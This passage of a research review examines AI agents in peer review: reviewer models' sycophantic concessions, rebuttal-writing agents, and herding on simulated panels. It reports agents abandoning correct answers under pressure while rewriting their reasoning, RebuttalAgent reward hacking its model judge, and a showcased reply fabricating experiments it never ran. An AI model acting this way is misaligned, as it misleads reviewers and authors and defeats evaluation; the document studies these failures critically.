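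Models of similar age differ a good deal, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested how strongly models side with a person who describes a conflict at work or at home. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Doubao Seed 1.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most. Models also tended to give more agreeable answers about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. This ranking may not hold for reviewing, because comforting someone after a quarrel is very different from withdrawing a criticism of a proof.

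### The effect of being contradicted in conversation

The conversation itself may be another cause. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models give way more easily to a person who contradicts them than to the same argument presented neutrally. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, and collected cases where two models' reasoning led to different answers.

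In one condition, the first model then received the second model's argument as a reply from the user. In the other, it saw the question and both answers in a new session and chose the better one. When the first model's answer was correct, the argument against it was wrong, so changing it was a mistake. The models always produced the most probable next word, which largely rules out random variation between runs. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

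| Model | Argument came as a user's reply | Answers shown side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Average of all eight models | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models (all but GPT-4o mini) gave up correct answers more often in conversation than in the side-by-side comparison. They gave up wrong answers more often too, so the conversation made them easier to persuade in general. On balance, the side-by-side comparison worked better. Kim and Khashabi report a measure equivalent to discrimination, which was 24.6 points for the comparison and 21.1 for the conversation.

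The wording of the reply had an even larger effect. When the user stated what the answer should be without giving reasons, the models abandoned 76% of their correct answers and 93% of their wrong ones. This was the most persuasive reply in the study, but its discrimination (the gap between those two rates) was only 17.1 points. A more formal message that also gave the answer without reasons led the models to abandon just 16% of their correct answers. Unlike the first message, though, it asked the model to assess the proposed answer and take its own earlier analysis into account, and that request may matter more than the tone.

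These results could help explain why Wang and colleagues found such widespread increases. A reviewer agent is supposed to judge an argument, as in the side-by-side condition, but the argument comes from someone disputing the agent's own review. The agent may concede more often if the prompt makes the exchange resemble an ordinary conversation.

Models can also agree without being contradicted in a second message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models agreed with users more often when the user's opinion was already in the first message. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition removed both the second message and the user who held the opposing view, so the models may be swayed by knowing which answer the user wants. If so, they could give way even when they haven't written a review first.

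This kind of capitulation can be hard to spot in the text. Kim and Khashabi observed that the models seldom apologised and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer. A revised review may therefore contain a sensible-looking argument for a score that the reviewer raised under pressure.

### When the reviewer cannot check the answer

The eight models abandoned 31% of their correct answers even when they saw the answers side by side and had no user to please, about two-thirds of the rate in conversation. Kim and Khashabi selected questions on which models disagreed, so the questions were harder than average, and the models probably often could not tell which argument was right.

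The quality of the argument did make a difference. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. When the models changed their answers, the opposing argument scored 0.9 points higher than the original on average. When they kept their answers, the original scored 2.6 points higher. But longer reasoning also made wrong answers more persuasive. In the formal messages, a full argument for the wrong answer overturned 45% of correct answers, while the same argument with half its sentences missing overturned 34%. A detailed rebuttal built on a subtle error may therefore be a harder test for a reviewer agent than a reply with no evidence.

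Checking a claim is harder when reviewing a paper than in a multiple-choice test, because the evidence may be spread over many pages, figures and proofs. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, model reviewers failed to detect errors and even described figures they had not received. A reviewer that invents the contents of a figure can't use that figure to check the authors' reply. If such a reviewer made a valid criticism without fully understanding the problem, it has little basis for defending the criticism when the authors deny it.

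These causes lead to different predictions about newer models. GPT 5.1 is the newest reviewer in any of the rebuttal experiments described here, and developers have since released much stronger models. If reviewers concede mainly because they can't check the authors' claims, stronger models should do so less often, especially on mathematical points they can work through themselves. If the main cause is training that rewards agreement, a model could find an error in a rebuttal and raise its score anyway.

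## Author agents that write the rebuttal

The author agents in these experiments were fairly simple. In early 2026, three teams published systems designed specifically to write rebuttals. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, which profiles the reviewer and learns to write replies that a model rates as convincing. *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes a system that looks for the line of defence that the paper best supports. *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) leaves the main choices to the human author.

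### From review to reply

All three systems break writing a rebuttal into similar steps. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the reviewer complains that a paper's method for hiding images inside other data recovers them much less accurately than a rival method called HiNet.

1. Split the review. A language model lists the separate criticisms and questions, so that the reply doesn't skip any. He and colleagues checked this step on 100 reviews and found that about 98% of the extracted comments were complete and accurate.

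2. Find the relevant passages. A text encoder turns the criticism and each paragraph of the paper into lists of numbers, and the system picks the paragraphs whose numbers are most similar to the criticism's. DRPG keeps 15 paragraphs, which cuts the text by about 75%.

3. Choose a response. The agent can concede that HiNet is more accurate, clarify that the reviewer misread the results, or dispute the criticism's importance, for instance because the new method performs a harder task.

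4. Write the reply. The model receives the criticism, the passages and the chosen response, and the system joins the replies into one rebuttal.

The second step can leave out the paragraph that would have answered the reviewer's objection. When Khatri and Patwardhan gave their system selected passages instead of the whole paper, its factual correctness fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

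The third step has changed the most since the first systems. Wu and colleagues trace the task to a 2023 system, Jiu-Jitsu, which matches each criticism to a stock reply. Han and colleagues found that these replies were often generic or impractical. One example is an offer to provide trained networks on request.

### Who decides whether to concede

DRPG never chooses to concede. Its instructions allow it only to clarify, or to justify the paper by arguing that the criticism doesn't undermine the main contribution. Han and colleagues left out concessions because language models already concede too readily, and new experiments because the system can't run any. They also barred promises, which could become a way to avoid answering. These reasons are sensible, but the restrictions leave DRPG without an honest answer to a criticism that is both correct and serious.

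To choose a defence, DRPG first has a language model suggest up to five without reading the paper. In the HiNet example, one guess is that the method is better than HiNet under certain conditions. A small neural network then rates how well each retrieved paragraph supports each suggestion, and a suggestion's score *s* is the average of its ratings. DRPG converts the scores into confidence values that add up to 1, using the formula exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ). It uses the top suggestion if its confidence is at least 0.8, which happens for about 62% of criticisms. Otherwise it writes the reply without a plan.

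Han and colleagues report that this planner is 98.64% accurate, but the test was easier than the real task. The planner had to pick the defence that human authors had used in a successful rebuttal from six candidates, the other five of which were machine-written. A version without access to the paper still got 61.55% right, compared with about 17% for guessing, so the wording alone was enough to identify many of the answers. When DRPG writes a real rebuttal, all the candidates are machine-written and may all be wrong.

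In one experiment, DRPG chose clarification for 66% of the points for which it compared types of defence. That is far above the shares of mistaken weaknesses and already answered questions in Ryu and colleagues' study. The papers differ, and a clarification can also explain something the authors wrote badly, but the gap suggests that DRPG attributes reviewers' points to misunderstanding too often.

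RebuttalAgent can concede, but it chooses its strategy by analysing the reviewer. It estimates the reviewer's recommendation, attitude, main concern and expertise, then classifies each comment, for example as a complaint about missing baselines. It has no label for whether the criticism is correct. He et al. call this analysis "theory of mind", a term from psychology for reasoning about what other people believe and want.

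Defend first judges whether each criticism in a review is valid, then drafts a reply. If the author dislikes a draft, Defend shows this judgement, and the author can correct it, along with the type of mistake the reviewer made and the proposed response. Responses to a valid criticism include conceding, answering, reporting a change already made and promising a future one. Responses to an invalid criticism include contradicting the reviewer and rejecting the request.

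The author's help matters because Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind Defend, makes these choices poorly. Its F1 was 0.53 out of 1 for judging whether criticisms were valid and 0.16 for choosing a response. But authors have an interest in the outcome, and if an author marks a valid criticism as mistaken, Defend will write the refutation.

### What the reported gains measure

| System | What guides the reply | Main test | Reported result |
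|---|---|---|---|
| RebuttalAgent | Approval from a model grader | Rebuttal-RM's scores for replies to 6,000 comments | 9.42 out of 10, up from 7.96 for the base model |
| DRPG | Similarity to the defences in successful human rebuttals | Comparisons by GPT-4o and scores from a simulated reviewer | GPT-4o preferred it to human rebuttals in 51 to 76% of cases, depending on the base model |
| Defend | The author's choices | A model judge on 185 parts of reviews, and six users | Users rated accuracy and refutation 3.92 out of 5 each |

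RebuttalAgent's reported 18.3% gain is a rise from 7.96 to 9.42 in scores from Rebuttal-RM, a judge that He and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 replies. They scored human authors' replies by hand and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score models' replies. Rebuttal-RM rates a reply's attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.812 across several measures, compared with 0.745 for GPT-4.1. But a false reply can score well on all four criteria, especially since the judge receives only selected passages from the paper.

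Human raters also found a gain. Three experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them, and gave RebuttalAgent 9.57 and its base model 8.50, a rise of 12.6%. RebuttalAgent's lead over the strongest models is less certain. The human raters put it ahead of OpenAI's o3, at 9.26, but GPT-5 gave o3 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83.

Han and colleagues trained a simulated reviewer to read a rebuttal and predict the human reviewer's final score. It was exactly right 71% of the time. However, 1,347 of the 2,097 scores in the evaluation data never changed, so repeating the first score would have been right about 64% of the time. Some first scores were missing from the data, so another model had estimated them from the discussion and the final score.

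This simulated reviewer gave papers an average score of 5.72 after human rebuttals and between 5.68 and 5.88 after DRPG's, depending on the base model. These differences are too small to support a strong claim that DRPG outperforms human authors. GPT-4o's preference for DRPG is clearer, but it was instructed to disregard promised revisions and to treat the aim of a rebuttal as convincing the reviewer, not admitting weaknesses. DRPG follows almost the same rules, while the human authors were free to concede. Three experts agreed with GPT-4o in 78% of a sample of comparisons, but those comparisons were between DRPG and a version of it without the planner.

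DRPG's scores also kept rising over three rounds of discussion with the simulated reviewer, although it had no new results. It may have explained the paper better each time, or the reviewer may have gradually given way. We can't tell which happened, because the experiment had no valid criticisms marked in advance.

Defend's automatic scores rose when someone made the right choices for the model. For four papers, Khatri and Patwardhan labelled which criticisms were valid and how the real authors had responded. With these labels, the system matched the real rebuttals' strength of refutation at a rate of 0.76, compared with 0.29 when it made its own predictions. Factual correctness rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Much of the gain in refutation was to be expected, since the labels showed when the real authors had refuted a criticism. The six users liked the tool, but the study did not compare rebuttals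 they wrote with and without it.

### When the reward is a model's approval

RebuttalAgent is the only one of the three that learns directly from a model's approval. He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 70,000 examples in which stronger models had analysed a comment, planned a strategy and rewritten the authors' reply. They then used reinforcement learning. The agent wrote five answers to each comment, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward was:

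R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response + 0.3 × diversity

A program checks the format. A copy of the agent from before reinforcement learning grades the rest, so He and colleagues call this a self-reward. The copy's instructions for grading the response appear to be Rebuttal-RM's, with the same four criteria, and both models started as Qwen3-8B. Part of the 18.3% gain may therefore come from the agent learning the criteria it is tested on.

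The best evidence that an agent can learn to raise a judge model's scores without raising human ratings comes from a variant of RebuttalAgent. He and colleagues replaced the self-reward with scores from Rebuttal-RM. Rebuttal-RM then scored the new version slightly higher overall, at 9.45 against 9.42, and higher on persuasiveness in all four categories of comment. Human raters gave it 8.96 overall, compared with 9.57 for the self-reward version, and rated its persuasiveness half a point lower. Rebuttal-RM had agreed with people better than any other judge before training, but it became a poor guide to human ratings once an agent had trained against it. Human raters gave 9.59 to a version trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the damage depends on the judge. He and colleagues reported only one version of each agent, and the human test was small.

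The diversity reward exists because, without it, the agent answered every comment by thanking the reviewer, listing several changes to the manuscript and declaring the concern resolved. These replies earned high scores on the other rewards without doing what those rewards were meant to encourage, which He and colleagues call reward hacking.

The diversity reward is a limited remedy because its grader is instructed to judge style and structure, not technical correctness. In the example from He and colleagues, a reviewer asked whether an algorithm had to start again from the beginning when new "evidence variables" were introduced. The version without the reward said it did, and the final version said it didn't. They prefer the second reply because it is more varied and natural, and don't discuss which answer is correct.

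He and colleagues don't report how many false statements RebuttalAgent made before and after reinforcement learning, so this evidence doesn't prove that the training made it less truthful. None of the three teams trained an agent to raise a reviewer's score for the paper. DRPG uses its simulated reviewer only to test the finished system, and RebuttalAgent is rewarded for the quality of its replies. But models have raised their scores after confident replies without evidence. An agent rewarded for higher scores would probably learn to write such replies, because they are easier to produce than good evidence and would earn the same reward.

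### What a text-only author agent can honestly offer

Authors can answer a reviewer by pointing to something already in the paper, supplying a new result or promising future work, and the reviewer should treat these answers differently. Researchers who label real rebuttals make similar distinctions. *RbtAct* (2026) distinguishes replies that defend the paper without changing it, replies that report a finished revision and replies that only plan one. Kargaran and colleagues also separate promises to change the final version from suggestions the authors accept for later research.

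A text-only agent can honestly answer a reviewer by pointing to a passage in the paper or by supplying a new argument, such as a missing step in a proof. The reviewer can check either kind of answer, and although it may be wrong, the agent doesn't have to claim that it did something it couldn't do.

The agent can't honestly claim a revision that nobody made, or report a new experiment unless the human authors or another program ran it. This rules out some of the most useful replies. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that a system able to run experiments and revise papers resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea.

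A promise is honest only if someone intends to keep it. A human author who uses Defend can have that intention, but in a simulation that ends with the decision, nobody will do the work. A reviewer also can't tell from a promise, even a sincere one, how the experiment will turn out. Rebuttal-RM's constructiveness score still rewards commitments to revise as well as specific actions taken, so it gives an author agent a reason to claim both.

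One of RebuttalAgent's showcased replies reports experiments that the agent had no means of running. A reviewer had asked how a paper defined its "canonical space", a fixed reference space for a changing shape, and whether the choice affected performance. The agent replied that "we have conducted additional experiments" and that one way of choosing sample points led to slightly faster convergence. For details, it cited "Section X.Y", a placeholder for a section number. He et al. present the reply as a good response to the reviewer's unstated wish for evidence. The base model's reply to the same comment claimed no additional experiments.

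He and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing comments that asked for new experiments from the training data. The canonical-space comment would probably have passed that filter, since it asks only whether a choice matters. The habit may come from the training examples, because real authors often run experiments during the rebuttal period and report them in their replies. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paper2Rebuttal* that a model trained on such replies memorises results that belong to other papers and then invents similar ones.

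Their own system, also called RebuttalAgent, handles requests for new experiments differently. It cannot produce a result itself, so it gives the authors the experiment as a task. If it drafts the rebuttal before they have finished, it writes "[TBD]" where the result should go, so both authors and reviewers can see what evidence is missing.

### Catching fabricated results

The first check is to compare the rebuttal with the paper. Any experiment or number missing from the paper needs a source, such as a log, code or a table from the authors. The checker needs the whole paper. Rebuttal-RM receives only selected passages, so it can't distinguish an invented result from one in a section it wasn't given.

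If the authors provide code, an agent can rerun it, but this often fails for innocent reasons. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) audited 133 results from conference papers. The code ran for only 48, and three of those had mismatched or incomplete outputs that the authors needed to address. Limited time or computing resources prevented a full reproduction of 68 results. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, but if the code runs and produces different numbers, that is a good reason to question the authors.

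The author agent is easier to test before anyone relies on it. An experimenter can give it the full paper and criticisms that only a new experiment could answer, but no tools for running code. Any new experimental result in its reply is then fabricated. Running this test on the same agent before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training for a model's approval makes fabrication more common.

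## How reviewers sway one another and the area chair

After the rebuttal, reviewers usually read one another's reviews too, and either the rebuttal or the other reviews can change a score. Reviewers' scores for the same ICLR paper end up closer together than they began, and simulated reviewers converge too. Scores should converge when reviewers share what they have noticed, but convergence can also be herding, in which a reviewer adopts an opinion because others hold it and not because of their reasons.

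### Telling herding from persuasion

Suppose two reviewers give the Dual-AC paper a 5, and a third gives it a 3 because Theorem 2 seems to repeat an earlier result. If a colleague explains that the earlier theorem needs an assumption that the new one drops, and the third reviewer checks this and moves to 5, the discussion has worked. If the colleagues write only that they liked the paper, and the third reviewer moves to 5 anyway, the final scores are the same, but nobody has answered the panel's only objection.

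With reviewer agents, an experimenter can separate the two by continuing the same first review several times. In one run, the reviewer sees only its colleagues' scores. In another, it sees only their reasons, without scores or verdicts. In a third, it sees the real reasons next to invented scores, which the experimenter has moved up or down at random. Invented scores contain no information about the paper, so a reviewer that follows them is herding. As with rebuttals, the experiment needs a control run in which the reviewer scores again without seeing anything new.

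A reviewer that responds to reasons can still be persuaded by bad ones. Planted errors can be used to test for this, as they are with rebuttals. One colleague points out a planted error while another, equally confident, objects to something that is correct. A reviewer that weighs reasons should accept the first criticism and reject the second.

A competent colleague's score is evidence about the paper, so an unsure reviewer who had to judge the paper alone could reasonably give it some weight. On a panel, however, the area chair already has that score. If the reviewer blends it into their own, the area chair counts the same opinion twice.

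Herding can leave the average score unchanged. If scores of 3, 5 and 7 become 4, 5 and 6, the average is still 5, and a conference that ranks papers by their averages makes the same decision. But the narrower spread makes the panel look surer to the area chair than it was. Herding distorts the average when reviewers move toward one colleague, such as the loudest or the first to speak.

Researchers can also compare two panels that judge the same papers separately. If discussion brings out sound reasons, the two panels should agree more afterwards. If the members merely settle on a common view, each panel becomes more unanimous but the two get no closer. In the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, their scores agreed hardly any better after discussion than before. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* recommends more experiments of this kind to find out what rebuttals and discussion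 do.

### AgentReview: two measures of spread

In AgentReview's baseline, ratings moved closer together after the rebuttal and discussion, with their standard deviation falling from 0.224 to 0.163. Jin and colleagues report this as a 27.2% fall and attribute it to pressure to conform. But other tables in their paper give standard deviations of 0.623 and 0.555 for the same baseline, with the same average ratings, which is a fall of only about 11%.

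Jin and colleagues define neither measure, but the larger pair fits the spread of all ratings pooled across papers, and the smaller pair fits the standard deviation of each paper's three ratings, averaged over the papers. The smaller pair can't be the spread of the papers' average ratings, because those averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 (0.623 divided by the square root of 3) even if the three reviewers' ratings were independent, and any agreement among the reviewers would make it larger.

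On this reading, the spread of ratings fell by 27% among reviewers of the same paper and by 11% across the whole conference. The 27% is the better measure of convergence, because the 11% also reflects differences between strong and weak papers, which discussion would not be expected to remove. Even so, the change was small. When one of three reviewers is a point away from the other two, the standard deviation of their ratings is 0.58. If no disagreement was larger than that, about 39% of papers had a lone dissenter at first and 28% had one at the end, so the dissent disappeared on roughly one paper in ten.

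Spread fell most, by 54%, on panels with one unknowledgeable reviewer, compared with 46% on panels with one responsible reviewer and 42% on panels with one knowledgeable reviewer. Jin and colleagues, however, write that convergence is particularly evident when a highly knowledgeable or responsible reviewer dominates the discussion. The panels with an unknowledgeable reviewer began further apart, and that reviewer may have deferred to colleagues who knew more. That could be sensible if the colleagues gave good reasons.

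Pressure to conform is one possible explanation of the convergence among reviewers, but AgentReview can't distinguish it from the others. The experiment doesn't separate the discussion from the rebuttal, and no condition shows reviewers only each other's scores or only each other's reasons.

### The ICML 2020 trial: does the first speaker matter?

Human reviewers converge too. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested one possible cause, that the decision on a paper depends on who opens the discussion. They had reason to suspect this from an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues, in which physicians judged the quality of care from hospital records. After discussing a record, the two physicians in a pair agreed more with each other but no more with other pairs.

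The trial used 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020. Stelmakh and colleagues chose papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed, since herding should matter most there. They randomly split the papers into two groups. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers to keep the same people in the discussion, so that only the order would differ. The openers could post two days before the other reviewers heard that the discussion was open, and nobody knew about the experiment.

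The requests changed who opened the discussions. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of them in the first group and 9% in the second. The openers' initial scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers herd behind the first speaker, papers with a positive opener should have done better.

ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the group with positive openers and 25% in the other group. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). The average score across all reviewers rose by 0.01 points in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these changes runs from −0.03 to 0.04, so the choice of opener can have had almost no effect on average scores. The interval for acceptance rates is wider and includes a benefit of up to one percentage point from a positive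 opener.

The reviewers nevertheless moved closer together. The standard deviation of a paper's scores started at about 1.1 in each group and fell by 0.23 points in one and 0.21 in the other, or roughly a fifth, which is not far from AgentReview's 27%. The openers also moved toward the middle. On average, positive openers lowered their scores by 0.10 points and negative openers raised theirs by 0.20.

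The trial therefore rules out a large effect of the first speaker, but not other kinds of herding, such as reviewers moving toward the majority. Reviewers could read all the reviews and scores by the time the discussion opened, so they may already have known where the majority stood. Any drift toward the majority would occur in both groups, so comparing them would not detect it. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a separate randomised study by Teplitskiy and colleagues, which found that social influence strongly affected experts' evaluations.

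Simulations can also be tested against these two findings. Simulated reviewers should converge by a realistic amount, and changing the order in which they speak should make little difference. The second test is easy to run with reviewer agents, because an experimenter can run the same discussion in both orders. It would also reveal whether a language model gives extra weight to whatever comes first or last in its prompt, a fault that people may not share.

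### Malicious and irresponsible colleagues

Convergence does more harm when a reviewer isn't trying to judge the paper fairly. Jin and colleagues replaced one, two or all three of AgentReview's ordinary reviewers with malicious ones.

| Panel | Ordinary reviewers, before → after | Malicious reviewers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | 5.05 → 5.11 | none |
| Two ordinary, one malicious | 5.07 → 4.93 | 3.13 → 3.25 |
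| One ordinary, two malicious | 5.21 → 5.11 | 3.50 → 3.49 |
| Three malicious | none | 3.53 → 3.36 |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows existed before any discussion. Malicious panels started 1.52 points below ordinary ones and ended 1.75 points below, so at most 0.23 points came from the later phases. Jin and colleagues describe the bottom row as an echo chamber, in which like-minded reviewers reinforce one another's opinions. But some of the 0.23 points may have a different cause, because a second rating gives a reviewer prompted to aim for rejection another chance to mark the paper down.

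The ordinary reviewers are more informative, since their prompts did not change. Their ratings rose by 0.06 points without a malicious colleague and fell by 0.14 with one, which is a modest influence. The influence did not grow when the ordinary reviewer was outnumbered. With two malicious colleagues, its rating fell by only 0.10 points and stayed more than a point and a half above theirs, whereas a reviewer that followed the majority should have moved much further.

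Irresponsible reviewers, who write hasty and superficial reviews, moved further toward their colleagues' ratings than malicious ones did. A lone irresponsible reviewer's rating rose from 4.14 to 4.42, about 30% of the way to its colleagues' average, while a lone malicious reviewer's moved about 6% of the way. One irresponsible reviewer had little effect on its two ordinary colleagues, whose ratings fell by 0.04 points. With two irresponsible reviewers, the remaining ordinary reviewer's rating fell by 0.25 points, from an unusually high 5.26 to 5.01. The introduction to AgentReview links this 0.25-point fall to biased reviewers, but the number comes from the experiment with irresponsible ones.

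Jin and colleagues also conclude that one irresponsible reviewer lowers everyone's commitment, because the updated reviews became 18.7% shorter on average, from 195.5 to 159.0 words. Their wording suggests that this average covers all three reviewers. If so, the irresponsible reviewer, which was prompted to dislike discussion, could account for the whole drop by writing about 86 words while the other two wrote as much as before. Separate word counts for the ordinary reviewers would show whether the carelessness spreads to them.

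A single malicious reviewer affected decisions far more than it affected its colleagues' ratings. It changed 37.1% of decisions compared with the baseline, and the paper's abstract presents this figure as the variation due to reviewers' biases. Some of it is probably random, since a reviewer described as benign changed 13%. Much of the rest may arise because AgentReview's scores are so close together. The malicious reviewer's ratings vary by more than 0.8 points from paper to paper, which is enough to change the ranking even after averaging with two colleagues' ratings. The malicious reviewer can therefore decide which papers are accepted without persuading anyone.

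### How much the area chair relies on the reviewers

Reviewers' influence on one another affects the outcome only as far as the area chair relies on them. In AgentReview, decisions matched the baseline's on 82.0% of papers with a conformist area chair, 82.4% with an inclusive one, and 69.4% with an authoritarian one, which mostly ignores the reviewers.

Jin and colleagues take the inclusive chair's close match with the baseline as a sign that this style integrates different viewpoints effectively. But the inclusive chair matched the baseline on only two more of the 523 papers than the conformist chair did. More importantly, the baseline is another run of the simulation, not a record of which papers were good, so an authoritarian chair that caught the reviewers' shared mistakes would also disagree with it. A comparison with ICLR's own decisions would be more informative, though those are imperfect.

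The result does suggest that the baseline area chair behaves much like one that follows or combines the reviews. It seems to depend heavily on the reviewers' ratings. When Jin and colleagues removed the ratings, leaving only the text of the reviews, the area chair's decisions matched the baseline's on 60.4% of papers, not far above the 56% expected by chance. The reviews may have been so alike in content that the text gave the area chair little basis for ranking papers. In that case, a small shift in ratings could change a decision even if the written arguments stayed the same.

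In a simulation published in January 2026, the area chair may also favor reviewers because of their reputation. Huang and colleagues track reputation with an adapted version of Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. Every reviewer starts at 1,500. After each paper, the area chair ranks the three reviews, and the reviewer who wrote the best one gains 100 points while the reviewer who wrote the worst loses 100. Six reviewer characters run on Gemini 2.5 Flash: an expert, a critic, a bluffer, an optimist, a consensus-seeking "harmonizer" and a lazy "skimmer".

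This arrangement is well suited to measuring herding, because reviewers see only the other reviews between their first version and their second. But Huang and colleagues report no comparison of scores before and after reviewers read one another's reviews. Their results concern the area chair, which matched ICLR's decisions on 55% of papers when it could not see the Elo ratings, 67% when it could, and 70% when the reviewers could see them too.

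These gains could be due to chance, because each setting had only 30 rounds of two papers. The published percentages exactly match 33, 40 and 42 correct decisions out of 60. They are also consistent with a sample in which ICLR had accepted only 22 of the 60 papers, in which case rejecting every paper would have been right 63% of the time.

Once reviewers could see their own ratings, the critic and the bluffer won back some of the rating points they had been losing, mostly by changing their tone, their confidence and which issues they raised. The substance of their reviews did not consistently improve. The area chair also became stricter, accepting about 24 papers instead of 36. It both awards the ratings and relies on them, so if it gives high ratings to reviews that merely sound rigorous, the reviewers who wrote them gain influence over its later decisions.

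### Eight models, worth fewer than three or so people

All the agents in AgentReview and the Elo simulation run on a single model. A panel of different models might be more independent, and Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested this in December 2026 on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They took up to eight models from different families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi), followed them through independent review, rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision, and compared each stage with records of what people had done.

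Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. They should have matched about eight if they had made their mistakes independently, but their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', meaning that they tended to be too generous or too harsh on the same papers. Even combined, the eight reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

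The reviewers' judgments moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the decision, and their shared errors persisted. When all eight models overlook the same weakness, none of them can bring it up in the discussion, and reading seven similar reviews may make each one more confident. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

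These results measure agreement with human reviewers, so a shared "error" could be a case where the models were right and the reviewers were wrong. That probably explains some of the correlation. It is less likely to explain the missing weaknesses, although human reviewers also raise mistaken criticisms.

The findings are compatible with King and Worthington's result that single AI reviews were better than expert human ones, because a review can be excellent even if a second review from another model adds little to it.

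### The effective number of reviewers

A standard statistical formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of a larger panel. It is an illustration, not the method Wei, Mueller and colleagues used. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a paper a score equal to its true merit plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ² (the standard deviation squared), and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*.

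The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*² = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The first *n* in the bracket comes from the reviewers' individual variances, and the rest from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of reviewers, each of which contributes *r*. If the errors were independent, the average of *m* reviewers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

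*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Reviewers on the panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 10 | 3.3 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise this above 3.3. The table also shows that eight models could be worth about the same as three people. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 and models' errors 0.3, three people are worth 2.5 independent reviewers and eight models 2.6. The models' correlation is three times the people's in this example, which is within the range that Wei, Mueller and colleagues found. The real correlations may differ from these, and so may the size of individual errors.

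The formula should use the scores reviewers give before reading one another's reviews. Suppose eight reviewers discuss a paper and all settle on the average of their first scores. Their errors are now identical, so *r* is 1 and the formula gives one effective reviewer, even though the shared score still contains information from all eight first scores. An area chair would be wrong to treat the eight matching scores as eight separate confirmations.

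AgentReview has a clear example of a shared error that averaging can't remove. Jin and colleagues told one, two or all three reviewers that certain papers had famous authors. For the weaker papers, which ICLR had rejected, they measured the overlap with the baseline's acceptances by dividing the number of papers accepted in both runs by the number accepted in either. The overlap was 0.364 when one reviewer was told, 0.154 when two were and 0.008 when all three were. When only one reviewer was biased, the other two kept the decisions fairly close to the baseline's, but when all three were biased, hardly any of the same papers were accepted.

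A panel can also be used to find flaws, not just to average scores. Only one reviewer needs to spot a flaw, and models differ more in the flaws they find than in the scores they give. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems raised the number of planted errors found from 71 to 93. Pooling helped more there than in the experiment by Wei, Mueller and colleagues, perhaps because planted errors are visible in the text, whereas many human criticisms concern matters such as significance or a missing comparison.

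*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* journals and measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. Two AI reviewers did so for 20.9% of their points, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A panel therefore loses little variety if an AI replaces one of several human reviewers, but a lot if AIs replace all of them. Three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had singled out, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

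Overlap among AI reviewers means that a third AI review contains fewer new points than a third human one. It doesn't prove that the reviewers share errors, since two perfect reviewers would find all the same flaws, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that compares human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, found excessive agreement among AI reviewers both on the same paper and across different papers. Agreement across papers is harder to explain as accurate reviewing, because different papers should have different flaws.

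### When the area chair is also a model

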